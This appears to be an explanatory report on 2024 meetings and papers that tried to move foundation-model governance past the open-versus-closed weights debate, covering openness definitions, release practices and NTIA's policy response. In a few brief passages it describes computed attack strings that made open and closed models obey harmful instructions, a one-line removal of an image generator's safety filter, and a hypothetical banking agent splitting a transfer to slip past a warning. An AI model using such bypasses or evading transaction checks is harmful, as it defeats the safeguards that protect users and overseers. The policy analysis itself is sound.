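# Attempts in 2024 to move the governance of foundation models beyond "open versus closed"

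## What was the dispute, and who met in 2024 to get past it?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Examples include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In 2023, whether companies should publish the weights of powerful models became one of the main disputes in AI policy, largely between supporters and opponents of "open" models. In 2024, several groups of experts met to replace that question with narrower, more practical ones. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and Columbia University held one of the two best-known meetings, the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, held the other, and its participants wrote a joint paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman,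 Baer and colleagues, 2024).

### What others can do with published weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a website, an app or an interface that lets other software send it requests (an API). Open-source AI is a stricter label that requires freedom to use, study, modify and share the system, though people still dispute its exact conditions. In 2023 many writers used "open source" for any model that could be downloaded. Meta called its Llama 2 model open source, although the licence barred commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

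Weights are one part of the AI stack, which also includes data, code, computing infrastructure and the product built on top. They drew most of the attention because they hold the result of a very expensive training run in a form that is easy to copy. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, put the computing cost of training a leading model at $10–100 million, while the finished weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture (the code that defines its structure) can write the remaining software needed to run it, or have a chatbot write it. They can then study the model's internals, run it where the developer cannot monitor it, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Meditron, a version of Meta's Llama for medicine, is one such adaptation listed in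 *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024).

Open weights give the same freedoms to people who want to do harm. Seger and colleagues pointed out that a user could switch off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, by deleting one line of code. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own API can inspect the training examples a customer sends, but nobody can do that when a user fine-tunes a copy on a private machine.

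A developer also cannot take the weights back once they are released. Meta at first gave the weights of the original LLaMA only to researchers it had approved case by case, but someone leaked them a week later, and they have been on the public internet ever since. If a developer finds a flaw after release, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and anyone exploiting the flaw has good reason to keep the old one.

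### The two positions in late 2023

In September 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, published the fullest statement of the case for caution, the paper by Seger and colleagues. They granted that open release had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI, and they thought that existing models had arguably not reached the level of capability at which the most extreme risks begin. They worried that the next models might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and concluded that developers should not publish some of these models, "at least not initially".

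The hardest part of their argument to answer is the comparison with ordinary software. Publishing source code tends to help defenders, because outsiders find bugs, maintainers fix them and users install the fixes. Seger and colleagues argued that each step works less well for a foundation model. Safety flaws take a lot of time and money to study, the fix is often neither obvious nor easy, and developers who have built products on the old weights may never adopt it. Attackers also get a complete copy to practise on and can train new abilities into it. If Seger and colleagues are right, the good record of open-source software is weak evidence of how open release of a very capable model would turn out.

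They also held that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways. One is staged release, which opens a model to a few testers first and expands access in steps until it reaches the public. Another is structured access, which gives outsiders defined, limited access for a particular purpose, such as an audit. (The Carnegie group later called either method "precautionary friction" when a developer uses it to check risks before publishing weights.) Because developers might not adopt these practices voluntarily, Seger and colleagues wanted governments to enforce them where the stakes were high enough, and listed liability law, licensing and fines among the options.

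The most widely signed reply was the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla and Columbia coordinated and released in October 2023, just before the British government's AI safety summit. Its 1,821 signatories included Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and serving ministers from France and Taiwan. They wrote that for safety and security, "openness is an antidote, not a poison". They conceded that malicious people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology, which outsiders cannot examine.

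Their best argument was about power as much as security. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, and Camille François of Columbia set it out a week later in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023). They argued that a handful of people in a few places were already deciding who could use AI and who benefited from it, and that government licensing of large models in response to speculative fears would entrench the companies already in control. The public would then have to trust those companies' account of what the models did. On this view, restricting weights harms the people best placed to notice when something has gone wrong.

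The two sides could read the same kind of evidence in opposite ways. In 2023 researchers used the weights of open models to compute strings of characters that, when added to a request, made a model obey harmful instructions. The strings also worked on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude. Seger and colleagues took this as a sign that publishing one model can expose the weaknesses of others. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who had researched attacks that get past safety filters, drew a different lesson at a workshop that Princeton and Stanford held in September 2023. He saw no guarantee that closed models were more secure than open ones, according to Klyman's *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models*. Both inferences seem sound, since open weights made the attack easier to develop and keeping weights secret did not stop it.

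The paper and the statement contradict each other less than the public quarrel suggests. Seger and colleagues defended an exception for some future models. The signatories rejected the idea that tight proprietary control is the only way to safety, and said they disagreed among themselves about how developers should release models. Both positions had gaps. Seger and colleagues could not point to an existing model that had crossed their line, and relied partly on a forecast by the developer Anthropic that serious biological misuse could become possible within two or three years. The signatories did not explain how public scrutiny would help once a dangerous model was on thousands of private machines.

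The remaining questions were how large the exception should be and who should decide when a model falls under it. At the same workshop, Daniel Ho of Stanford suggested starting from marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. The camps also had more contact with each other than the slogans implied. Stella Biderman of the non-profit lab EleutherAI, Irene Solaiman of the model-hosting company Hugging Face and Peter Cihon of GitHub had commented on the paper by Seger and colleagues, and all three attended the first Columbia meeting a few months later.

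### Why agreement became urgent

Governments were about to write rules. In his executive order on AI of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public on powerful models with "widely available" weights, the order's phrase for open weights, and to report on what policy should be. The task went to a Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, as NTIA (2024) recounted when it released the report that July. It asked for comments in February 2024, the month of the first Columbia meeting, and the openness side used the opportunity. In March Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, sent a joint letter urging "great caution" about regulating the publication of open models, as Mozilla (2024) reported. Mozilla's own longer submission drew on the Columbia discussions, and so did those of Meta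 and Hugging Face. (The order did not last. In January 2025 President Trump told officials to review everything done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy, in an order printed in the Federal Register (2025).)

In Europe the pressure came from the AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI. As negotiators finished the text in autumn 2023, one of the main unresolved issues was whether open foundation models should get exemptions. Exemptions are valuable to the companies that qualify, so the definition of "open" came to matter legally and commercially before specialists had agreed on one. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, the main paper from the first Columbia meeting, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) wrote that a more careful discussion could not wait because European and American rules were approaching.

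Meanwhile, companies no longer fit neatly into the two camps. Google published the weights of its Gemma models but kept its Gemini models closed. By mid-2024, a growing number of major labs were mixing open and closed releases, according to Bateman and colleagues. A debate about being "for" or "against" open models was of little use to companies that did both, or to the officials who had to regulate them.

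### The meetings

Before the 2024 meetings, William Isaac of Google DeepMind had described release as a gradient between open and closed at the Princeton and Stanford workshop, and Seger and colleagues had called the choice between the two a false dichotomy. Participants in the 2024 meetings tried to turn this idea into documents policymakers could use.

The first Columbia meeting produced a technical summary, *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* by Marda (2024), and a companion brief for policymakers before the framework paper came out in May. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil-society groups, had a more specific worry. GitHub complained in *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* that policymakers often understood the controls available to a closed developer better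 than they understood open collaborations spread over many organisations. The second Columbia meeting turned from defining openness to safety tools for open models, and François, Péran and colleagues (2025) published its proceedings as *A Different Approach to AI Safety*.

| Meeting in 2024 | Hosts | Size | Participants | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Convening on Openness and AI, 29 February | Mozilla; Columbia's Institute of Global Politics | Over 40 | Open-source AI companies, non-profit labs, civil society, researchers, funders | Technical and policy summaries; framework paper by Basdevant and colleagues (May) |
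| Workshop on open foundation models, 11 April | Partnership on AI; GitHub | No figure published; the report thanks 28 people | Industry, universities, civil society | Report on reducing risks, by Srikumar and colleagues (11 July) |
| Carnegie meeting, Bellagio, Italy, late April | Carnegie Endowment | 18 co-authors | AI labs, universities, think tanks, civil society | Joint paper by Bateman and colleagues (23 July) |
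| Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, San Francisco, 19 November | Mozilla; Columbia's Institute of Global Politics; France's AI Action Summit as co-sponsor | Over 45 | Developers, researchers, civil society, officials | Research agenda; proceedings by François and colleagues (June 2025) |

The guest lists matter because people who already agree can easily reach a consensus. The first Columbia meeting grew directly out of one side of the dispute. In *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety*, the meeting's organisers François, Bdeir and Péran (2024) trace the series to the joint statement. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) names 44 participants. Nineteen of them are among the 82 people named at the head of the statement, and eleven had a post, project or fellowship at Mozilla or one of its offshoots. LeCun attended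 for Meta, which publishes its models' weights. Nobody on the list worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

The participants disagreed mostly about the form openness should take. Some favoured staged release, others cared more about parts of the stack other than weights, and others wanted every part as open as possible. Some valued openness for its own sake, and some as a means to competition or accountability. Such a group is well suited to working out what "open" means, but its conclusions cannot show that the sceptics have been persuaded.

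Carnegie invited the sceptics. The paper's signatories included Elizabeth Seger, by then at the British think tank Demos, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models closed, and Polina Zvyagina of Meta. Others came from Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the research institute RAND, and Janet Napolitano, a former US secretary of homeland security, also signed. The 18 authors spent several days at the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre in Bellagio. Only two of them, Deborah Raji and Aviya Skowron, are among the leading names on the joint statement. That Seger and a policy director at Meta signed the same text is better evidence of a truce than anything the first Columbia meeting could have produced, even though they signed as individuals and did not commit their employers.

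Four people took part in both the Columbia and Carnegie discussions: Raji, a Mozilla fellow and researcher at Berkeley; Skowron of EleutherAI; Solaiman of Hugging Face; and Glenn Brown, a consultant and board member of Creative Commons. Through them, the Carnegie group had firsthand knowledge of the Columbia discussions, and some of the similarity between the two groups' conclusions may be because the same people helped write them. Skowron is the only person named in the papers from all four meetings.

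The second Columbia meeting drew a broader group than the first. The participants listed in Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* include staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and the chipmaker Nvidia, as well as an adviser from the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models at the time. Anthropic was again absent.

OpenAI is absent from all four lists, but the Carnegie authors thanked its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, for comments on their paper, which he did not sign. The lists also include no Chinese developer, although weights published in China are as easy to download as any others.

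## How did the Columbia convening and similar meetings describe openness?

Participants in the first Columbia meeting started from the difficulty of applying the term "open source" to foundation models. The term comes from software, where anyone who has the source code can read a program, change it and build it again. With a foundation model, the code alone is not enough to inspect or reproduce the result of training. Basdevant and colleagues responded by listing everything a developer could publish and what each part would be useful for.

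### The parts of a model and of a system

Their list begins with the model, which has three kinds of artifact: datasets, code and weights. The datasets include the huge collections of web text used in the main phase of training, smaller sets for fine-tuning, records of which answers people preferred, and the questions and prompts developers use for testing. The code ranges from scripts that clean the data to software that serves answers to users. The weights include the final version, checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training), compressed copies, copies adapted to one task, and the weights of reward models, which grade a model's answers during training.

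Access to one part of a model does not replace access to another. Researchers need the training text to find out how much hate speech a model was trained on, and the checkpoints to study how its abilities develop. The test prompts matter too, because changes in spacing or punctuation can noticeably shift a model's score.

People usually use a model as part of a system, which also includes infrastructure below the model, such as chips and cloud services, and a product above it, such as a chat window. Basdevant and colleagues treat documentation, safeguards and licensing as attributes that any part can have. For example, a dataset and a set of weights can each have their own licence and description. This helps to distinguish whether a file is public from whether its licence lets others do what they want with it, which people often confuse.

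Basdevant and colleagues also distinguished open models from open systems, as the EU's AI Act does. A company can build a closed chatbot on an open-weight model and add a content filter, a search function and usage logs that outsiders never see. These additions may make the system safer than the model or introduce new risks. Many requests also cannot be judged without context that the model lacks. A request to write an email asking for account details could come from a bank or a fraudster, and the model has no information to distinguish them. A mail provider that sees the message going to ten thousand strangers has a much better chance of identifying fraud. The researchers therefore thought it was not enough to assess the safety of the model alone.

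Their argument works best when somebody responsible runs the system, because someone who downloads the weights to do harm will leave the filter out. They listed the removal of safeguards among their unresolved questions.

### Why the framework has no pass mark

Specialists had already tried to measure openness in several ways. In February 2023 Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face proposed a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. Her scale ranks models by openness instead of sorting them into open and closed, but two models at the same level can still lack quite different components.

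Other groups preferred scores. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands rated chat models on 13 criteria, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index used 100 indicators. EleutherAI criticized the Stanford index, arguing that scoring can turn transparency into a goal in itself, when it should be a means to ends such as accountability.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wanted a yes-or-no test of whether a model is open. A law that exempts open models needs such a test, since a company either qualifies or does not. Yes-or-no and graded approaches overlap in practice. Basdevant and colleagues classified the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework as a yes-or-no approach, although it ranks releases in three classes, from those that include only the minimum needed to use a model to those that include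 every component under an open licence.

The Columbia convening's paper sets no threshold of its own for calling a system open, mainly because people want openness for different purposes, and each purpose calls for different parts of the system. A start-up that wants to compete with a large lab needs weights and a permissive licence, whereas an auditor looking for bias may care more about the training data. Others can apply their own requirements to the paper's description of openness, and the paper includes an example that matches the description against the Linux Foundation's list.

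The group probably also had a diplomatic reason for not setting a common threshold for openness. Yann LeCun of Meta and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative both co-wrote the paper with others. In July 2023 the Initiative had publicly declared that the licence of Meta's Llama 2 was not open source, and any common threshold would have forced the group to settle that dispute. Without a threshold, an official who must decide whether a release deserves an exemption gets a good list of questions from the framework but no answer. The framework also covers only systems whose weights can at least be downloaded, so it is of little use for assessing a closed model with excellent documentation.

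### Two "open" releases compared

Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit lab in Seattle, published in late 2025, shows how the inventory can be used. The team's announcement, Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, lists training data, code, checkpoints, training logs and a detailed report as part of the release. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reports that the training set, Dolma 3, contains six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and that the models are under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

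The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in early November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and uses about 104 billion of them at a time. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the company's own licence. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) points out that the announcement was a launch post rather than a technical report.

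| Part | Olmo 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public | No release announced |
| Training code | Public | No release announced |
| Final weights | Public; 7 and 32 billion parameters | Public; 2.8 trillion parameters |
| Checkpoints from training | Public | No release announced |
| Documentation | Technical report and training logs | Launch post with test results |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Moonshot's own |
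| Product | Ai2's online playground | Moonshot's apps and API |

Suppose Olmo 3 and Kimi repeat the same false medical claim. A researcher can search Olmo 3's training text for the source and check at which stage of training the error appeared. With Kimi, the researcher can measure the error and try to train it away, but cannot trace its source.

Kimi is still the more valuable release for many users. A business that wants to run a strong coding model on its own servers, for example, has little use for six trillion tokens of training text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Olmo's developers compared their models mainly with others of similar size.

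The licences also differ in important ways. *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that Moonshot required businesses and other large-scale users to obtain commercial licences for the preceding model, Kimi K3. A large company could download such a model in minutes and still need permission to use it.

Developers can apply safeguards to parts of an AI system that outsiders cannot see. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before it released the weights. Outsiders can test how the finished model behaves, but without the data they cannot check what the company removed.

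Even careful organisations use the labels loosely. In October 2026 Ai2 headlined an announcement "Open-sourcing AstaBrief" and then described the model as "open-weights".

### Is training data source code?

Basdevant and colleagues listed four points of agreement and 22 disputed questions. The participants agreed that openness in AI is about more than software, that open models save others some of the cost of training, that models should cover more languages and cultures, and that open weights do not necessarily make a model open source. The last point does not specify what a developer must publish for a model to count as open source.

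The hardest question in defining openness was whether training data counts as source code. Some developers compare training to compiling, the step that turns readable source code into a program a machine can run. On that view, the data is the source and the weights are the compiled program, so publishing only the weights does not publish the source. Others reply that people routinely modify models without the original data, by fine-tuning the weights.

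Both descriptions are accurate, so the answer depends on which changes to a model matter. Fine-tuning is enough to teach a model legal vocabulary. But if part of the training data turns out to be fraudulent, or someone withdraws consent to its use, there is no simple way to remove it from the weights, as Basdevant and colleagues noted. The developer has to retrain the model, and an outsider can do that only with the data. This favours the stricter side. The strongest argument for the other side is that privacy and copyright prevent many developers from sharing their data, so a strict rule would exclude models built on, for example, medical records.

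People also disagreed about licensing. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI defended standard open-source licences because they make the legal position clear and let projects combine their code, and she thought custom licences harmed the field. One objection is that licences written for code may not suit weights, which are closer to data. Some developers also want to forbid harmful uses, which an approved open-source licence cannot do. Whether only licences approved by the Initiative should count therefore remained in dispute. Research cited in the paper found that more than 70 percent of popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face had no specified licence.

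The Open Source Initiative began drafting a definition of open source AI in 2023. Its April 2024 draft turned the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system into licensing conditions for 11 components from the Linux Foundation's list. Version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, released in October 2024, requires developers to release the code and weights on terms the Initiative approves. As a compromise on training data, developers need not publish all of it, but they must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system and say where to get any data that others can obtain.

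Free-software groups and Meta objected to the Initiative's new definition for opposite reasons. The Free Software Foundation, which had begun work on its own criteria, said a machine-learning application could be called free only if its training data also respected users' freedoms. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy wrote that the definition eroded the meaning of "open source". Meta's Llama 2 had failed the Initiative's trial of the definition, while an earlier version of Olmo had passed. Meta said that no single definition of open-source AI existed.

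François and colleagues later credited the Initiative with further clarifying the boundaries of the field. The Initiative gave officials and buyers a published test, which participants at the Columbia convening had declined to write. But people who considered data to be source code were not persuaded, and the Initiative has no power to stop a company from using the label. Olmo 3 largely avoids the dispute because its developers published the data. Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to fail the test on the data requirement alone, whatever its licence permits.

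### Rules for applications and duties for each company

*Policy Readout* (Tiwari, 2024), the Columbia group's brief for policymakers, sets out benefits and drawbacks for each part of the stack and asks governments to fund open research, widen access to computing power and update competition law. It also calls for legally mandated risk assessments of certain AI applications before widespread deployment. These would cover privacy, security, safety and human rights, and regulators could review them and enforce compliance. Independent audits would begin under voluntary standards and eventually become part of binding law.

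This was a real concession to regulation, since so many people at the meeting had signed the joint statement. But it covered applications rather than the release of weights, which Seger and colleagues wanted governments to control. A hospital's diagnostic tool would need an assessment, but a company publishing a powerful general-purpose model might not. The brief lists only malicious alteration and "unauthorised use" as drawbacks of open weights. It omits biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, which were among the dangers that had started the dispute.

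Madhulika Srikumar of the Partnership on AI reviewed Tiwari's brief. Two weeks after it came out, her organisation and GitHub held their workshop on who should do what. Srikumar and colleagues turned the discussion into 15 safeguards and named a primary actor, sometimes several, for each. They focused on companies that train models, companies that adapt them, hosting services such as Hugging Face, and application developers.

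They illustrated the division of labour with sexual images of real people made without their consent. The original developer can screen its training data. Developers and adapters can add filters, a hosting service can remove models tailored to producing such images, and an application can detect the images and let users report them. Social networks can then limit their spread. Sharing the work this way means no company has to stop the abuse alone, which none could do with an open-weight model.

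Srikumar and colleagues complained that policymakers focus on the original developers and overlook everyone else. Yet they make those developers a primary actor for 12 of the 15 safeguards, compared with six for application developers and five for hosting services. Companies that adapt models have primary responsibility for only one, safety measures for a specific use, though they have a supporting role in seven others.

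The report acknowledges that some of these measures are weak. Usually only the rights holder can enforce a licence that bans harmful uses, and the licence's restrictions may push people towards models with fewer conditions. A hosting service can monitor how people use a model on its own servers but not on their laptops. For these reasons, Srikumar and colleagues distinguished reckless use, which product-safety rules can reduce, from deliberate misuse, which may call for defences elsewhere, such as security checks at biological laboratories.

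They also recommended a staged release for models that can act directly in the world, for instance by executing commands online. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro resembled this, since the model was available in the company's apps and API for about twelve days before the weights came out. But Moonshot had announced the deadline for releasing the weights on the first day, so the interval looks more like a product schedule than a check that could have delayed publication.

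### What the November meeting added

Participants in the second Columbia meeting took up the idea that safety depends on the whole system and discussed what tools a developer would need to act on it. A working group of twelve spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper. François and colleagues then mapped existing tools for five kinds of hazard, including child abuse material, privacy leaks and prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions. For each hazard, they looked at every stage after the main training, from collecting data for fine-tuning to monitoring the finished product.

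The map showed large gaps in the available safety tools. It listed no open benchmark for testing a model's safety for children. Filters for abuse images compared files with digital fingerprints of known images, so they missed new ones, including AI-generated ones. Most content filters handled only English text in chatbots. Many defences against manipulated prompts were still research prototypes, and developers had few tools for monitoring a model once it was in use.

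From these gaps the group drew five research priorities:

- ways for affected communities to help shape safety tools;
- content filters that work across languages and media and that developers can adapt;
- a clearer and more complete set of open safety tools;
- safeguards for agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf;
- harms that the usual definitions of safety leave out.

The work on agents illustrates system safety most concretely. François and colleagues imagined a banking assistant that can check balances, save payment templates and schedule transfers. Each ability is harmless alone, but together they would let the assistant replace one $30,000 transfer, which would trigger a warning, with three transfers of $9,999 at three in the morning. A safeguard that examines each action separately would miss the pattern.

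For the last priority, they compared AI to cars. A safety standard can protect only the driver, or it can protect pedestrians too, and a bigger car may be safer for the driver but more dangerous for pedestrians. They thought AI developers paid too much attention to users and too little to people such as patients, asylum seekers or civilians in a war, whose lives an AI system may affect even if they never use it.

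The study mainly covered accidental harm and deliberate misuse by people with little skill. It left out highly capable attackers and most of what developers can do during the main phase of training. This was sensible because most developers who build on open models face everyday failures far more often than sophisticated sabotage. But the participants therefore did not test their view of safety on the case that worried Seger and colleagues most, a skilled and determined person with a private copy of a very capable model.

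### When publishing the parts is not enough

A later criticism came from Tamara Paris and Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University, who share the Columbia group's hopes for openness. They distinguish the properties of a release, such as its licence and available files, from the actions it makes possible and from the effects people want, such as autonomy. In *When Openness Fails* (2025), they argue that developers can get the properties right without enabling those actions or achieving those effects.

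They imagine an organisation that publishes the weights, code and training data of a language model for a minority dialect, under terms that let anyone use and change it. This release is close to perfect by the Columbia inventory, but it may do little for the dialect's speakers if they cannot afford the computing power, do not know that "open source" means they may alter the model, or depend on the original organisation to keep it running. They borrow from system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how interactions between people, machines and institutions cause accidents. They conclude that an assessment should consider who is meant to use a release, under what constraints, and for how long.

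Basdevant and colleagues recognised part of this, including infrastructure in their diagram and warning that the cost of hardware could leave influence with well-resourced labs even when models are open. But they offered no way to judge whether a given group could use a given release. Comparing Olmo and Kimi shows why this matters. At one byte per parameter, the larger Olmo 3 takes up about 32 gigabytes, which fits on a single data-centre chip. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 2,800 gigabytes, roughly eleven times the upper figure that Seger and colleagues gave in 2023 for typical weights. Even if its licence permitted every kind of modification, most people who downloaded it would be unable to fine-tune it.

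So far, Paris and Rismani offer only a fictional case and no data on how often open releases disappoint the people they are meant for. Their approach would also be hard to write into law. If openness depends on the audience, the same files could count as open for a university with a computing cluster and closed for a village school, and their status could change when chip prices rise. A list of published parts is cruder, but a regulator can check it on the day of release.

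## What did the Carnegie group agree on, and how far did the agreement reach?

After participants in the Columbia meetings described what a developer can release, the 18 people who met in Bellagio discussed when a developer should hold something back. On July 23, 2024, Bateman and colleagues published the result, which lists seven points on which they saw agreement emerging, with qualifications, and 17 open questions.

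### The seven points

The group began by dismissing the quarrel between open and closed, writing that both kinds of model have legitimate uses and will continue to exist side by side. For the vast majority of models released so far, they knew of no harm from public access that outweighed the apparent benefits. But they thought a small number of models, mostly future ones but possibly a few that already existed, could be dangerous enough to justify a more restricted release.

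The second point, that openness comes in many kinds and degrees, matches what the Columbia participants had concluded. Publishing weights is not always necessary for openness, and not always enough. An open-weight model with a permissive licence may be poorly documented and work badly in languages other than English, while a transparently run charity could keep its model's weights private and give users in poor countries a lot of free help. The Carnegie group added that the aims of openness can conflict, and that publishing weights can improve safety in some ways and reduce it in others.

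Third, releasing weights tends to increase both the good and the harm a model can do, though not always equally, and the harm can be irrevocable. But a closed model loses its safety advantage if the developer does not monitor how customers use it, and an open model that costs too much to run does little to widen access.

The fourth point is that developers should base release decisions on marginal risks and marginal benefits. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only what a search engine already offers, releasing it adds little danger. More capable models need stricter testing before release and closer monitoring afterwards. Bateman and colleagues did not settle what developers should compare a model with, and they called analysis of a model's whole environment "extremely difficult".

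Fifth, the group lacked compelling evidence that any major AI company had released an open model that it clearly should not have. It called this judgment tentative because nobody yet knew how to measure a model's overall effect. It also excluded small models from the judgment, including some that people build to do harm, and described them as a known but neglected problem.

The sixth point concerns values. The evidence is always incomplete, so two developers with identical test results can reach different decisions if one tolerates more risk. The group did not say how much risk was acceptable. It asked developers to reason carefully, apply their standards consistently, consider more than profit and explain their decisions publicly. Until then, a few companies had made most release decisions, largely in private. Who should make these decisions in future, and with what powers, remained open.

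Finally, open models are not open-source software. Many of their licences do not meet the definition of open-source software, and an expert can analyse a program from its code far more fully than anyone can yet analyse a model, even with access to all its parts. The two are still connected, because developers build models with open-source tools and advocates of both appeal to many of the same values.

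### What each side conceded

People on the cautious side accepted open release as a positive and lasting part of AI. They also signed a statement that no major company had clearly made a mistake so far, which makes it hard to argue for restricting models already released. Supporters of openness accepted that some models may be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that publication can do irreversible harm. They also agreed to distinguish models from open-source software, which partly weakened their favourite comparison. One of the Carnegie group's reasons for the distinction, that outsiders cannot fully inspect a model, supports the doubts Seger and colleagues raised about that comparison in 2023.

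Precautionary friction connects the two sets of concessions. Suppose a lab finishes a model that is much better at biology than anything available to the public. It could first give access to a few biosecurity specialists, then offer the model through an API while watching for misuse, and publish the weights only if the results were reassuring. People who favor openness can accept this because publication remains possible, perhaps within months, and sceptics can accept it because the only irreversible step comes last. The two sides would then disagree about how much evidence to require before publication, rather than whether to publish.

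Bateman and colleagues recommended friction for models with particularly harmful capabilities and, "in many cases", for the most advanced models before their weights are released. The wider recommendation makes sense because a developer often cannot tell whether a new model has such capabilities until someone has tested it.

The method has practical weaknesses that the paper does not resolve. Structured access can fail to keep weights private, as the leak of the first LLaMA showed. Watching people use a model through an API shows only how it behaves with its safeguards on, so to learn what would happen after publication, testers have to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes themselves, as an attacker would. The paper also sets no minimum length for the delay and does not say what result should stop a release or who should oversee the process. A company could therefore apply the term "precautionary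 friction" to a two-week product preview or to keeping its weights private permanently.

### How much the agreement proves

The authors wrote that the paper "can only speak for its authors" and that its points were not commitments by them or their organisations. A Meta policy director's signature therefore did not commit Meta to delaying a release, and Anthropic had not endorsed open weights. Carnegie also chose the participants, who were a more mixed group than those at the first Columbia meeting. But people who accept an invitation to spend several days looking for common ground are probably more willing to find it than their colleagues.

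Bateman and colleagues wrote that the open and closed camps in the wider debate had begun to converge. Their evidence was that more labs were releasing some models openly and keeping others closed, that several papers and workshops had moved past the two-sided picture, and that many comments to the US government were nuanced. The labs' behavior is weak support for this, since a company may give away a small model and sell access to its best one purely for commercial reasons, whatever its staff think about safety.

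The wording of several points also allows opposite decisions. Suppose tests show that a new model gives a novice some help with growing a dangerous microbe. One developer compares the model with textbooks and search engines, finds a small added risk and large benefits for medical research, and publishes the weights. Another compares it with closed chatbots that refuse such requests, finds a large added risk, notes that the harm would be permanent, and withholds the weights. Both have weighed marginal risks and benefits and can explain their reasoning in public, so the seven points give no ground for preferring either decision.

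The finding about past releases is also weaker than it may sound, because it covers only major companies and clear mistakes. The same authors called the monitoring of released models "embryonic at best", and if few people are looking for harm, a lack of evidence for it is only mildly reassuring.

The authors could fairly reply to critics who said they settled little that they had offered the points as reference points for discussion and listed the harder questions separately. The agreement was not empty, since nobody who accepts the points can hold that governments should keep foundation models closed by default, that no model should ever be withheld, or that a company owes the public no explanation for a release. But it does not establish that the two camps had converged. What happened in Washington and Sacramento over the next ten weeks gives a better idea of how far they had.

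### Washington chooses to wait

The report that President Biden had ordered from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) came out on July 30, a week after the Carnegie paper. (Bateman and colleagues credited the government's request for public comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but it came from NTIA, another agency in the Commerce Department.) Officials chose the second of three options listed in NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*: restrict the weights of powerful models, monitor them and build the capacity to respond, or simply accept and promote openness.

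NTIA's *Recommendations* argued that the evidence on marginal risk was insufficient either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. A ban would also have made evidence harder to gather, because researchers would have had fewer open models to study. The report therefore proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each kind of risk, and act when a threshold was crossed. Possible actions ranged from safeguards outside the models, such as controls on dangerous physical materials, to a ban on publishing certain weights. The report recommended considering limits on access only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

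NTIA's officials noted that once a capability appears in an open-weight model, it may be impossible to withdraw, so a restriction works best if it comes earlier. They proposed treating the best closed models as an early warning rather than waiting for something to go wrong. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, the government has until open models catch up to decide what to do, a period they called the "policymaking runway". They also wanted criteria for which models should be tested before anyone publishes the weights. This comes close to precautionary friction, with the government defining who must test.

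The officials acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, as the plan required. They also warned that simple measures of size go out of date. Biden's order had included having tens of billions of parameters in its definition of the models of concern, but the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 soon beat the 70-billion version of Llama 2 on several tests. Restrictions would also work only if other countries adopted similar ones.

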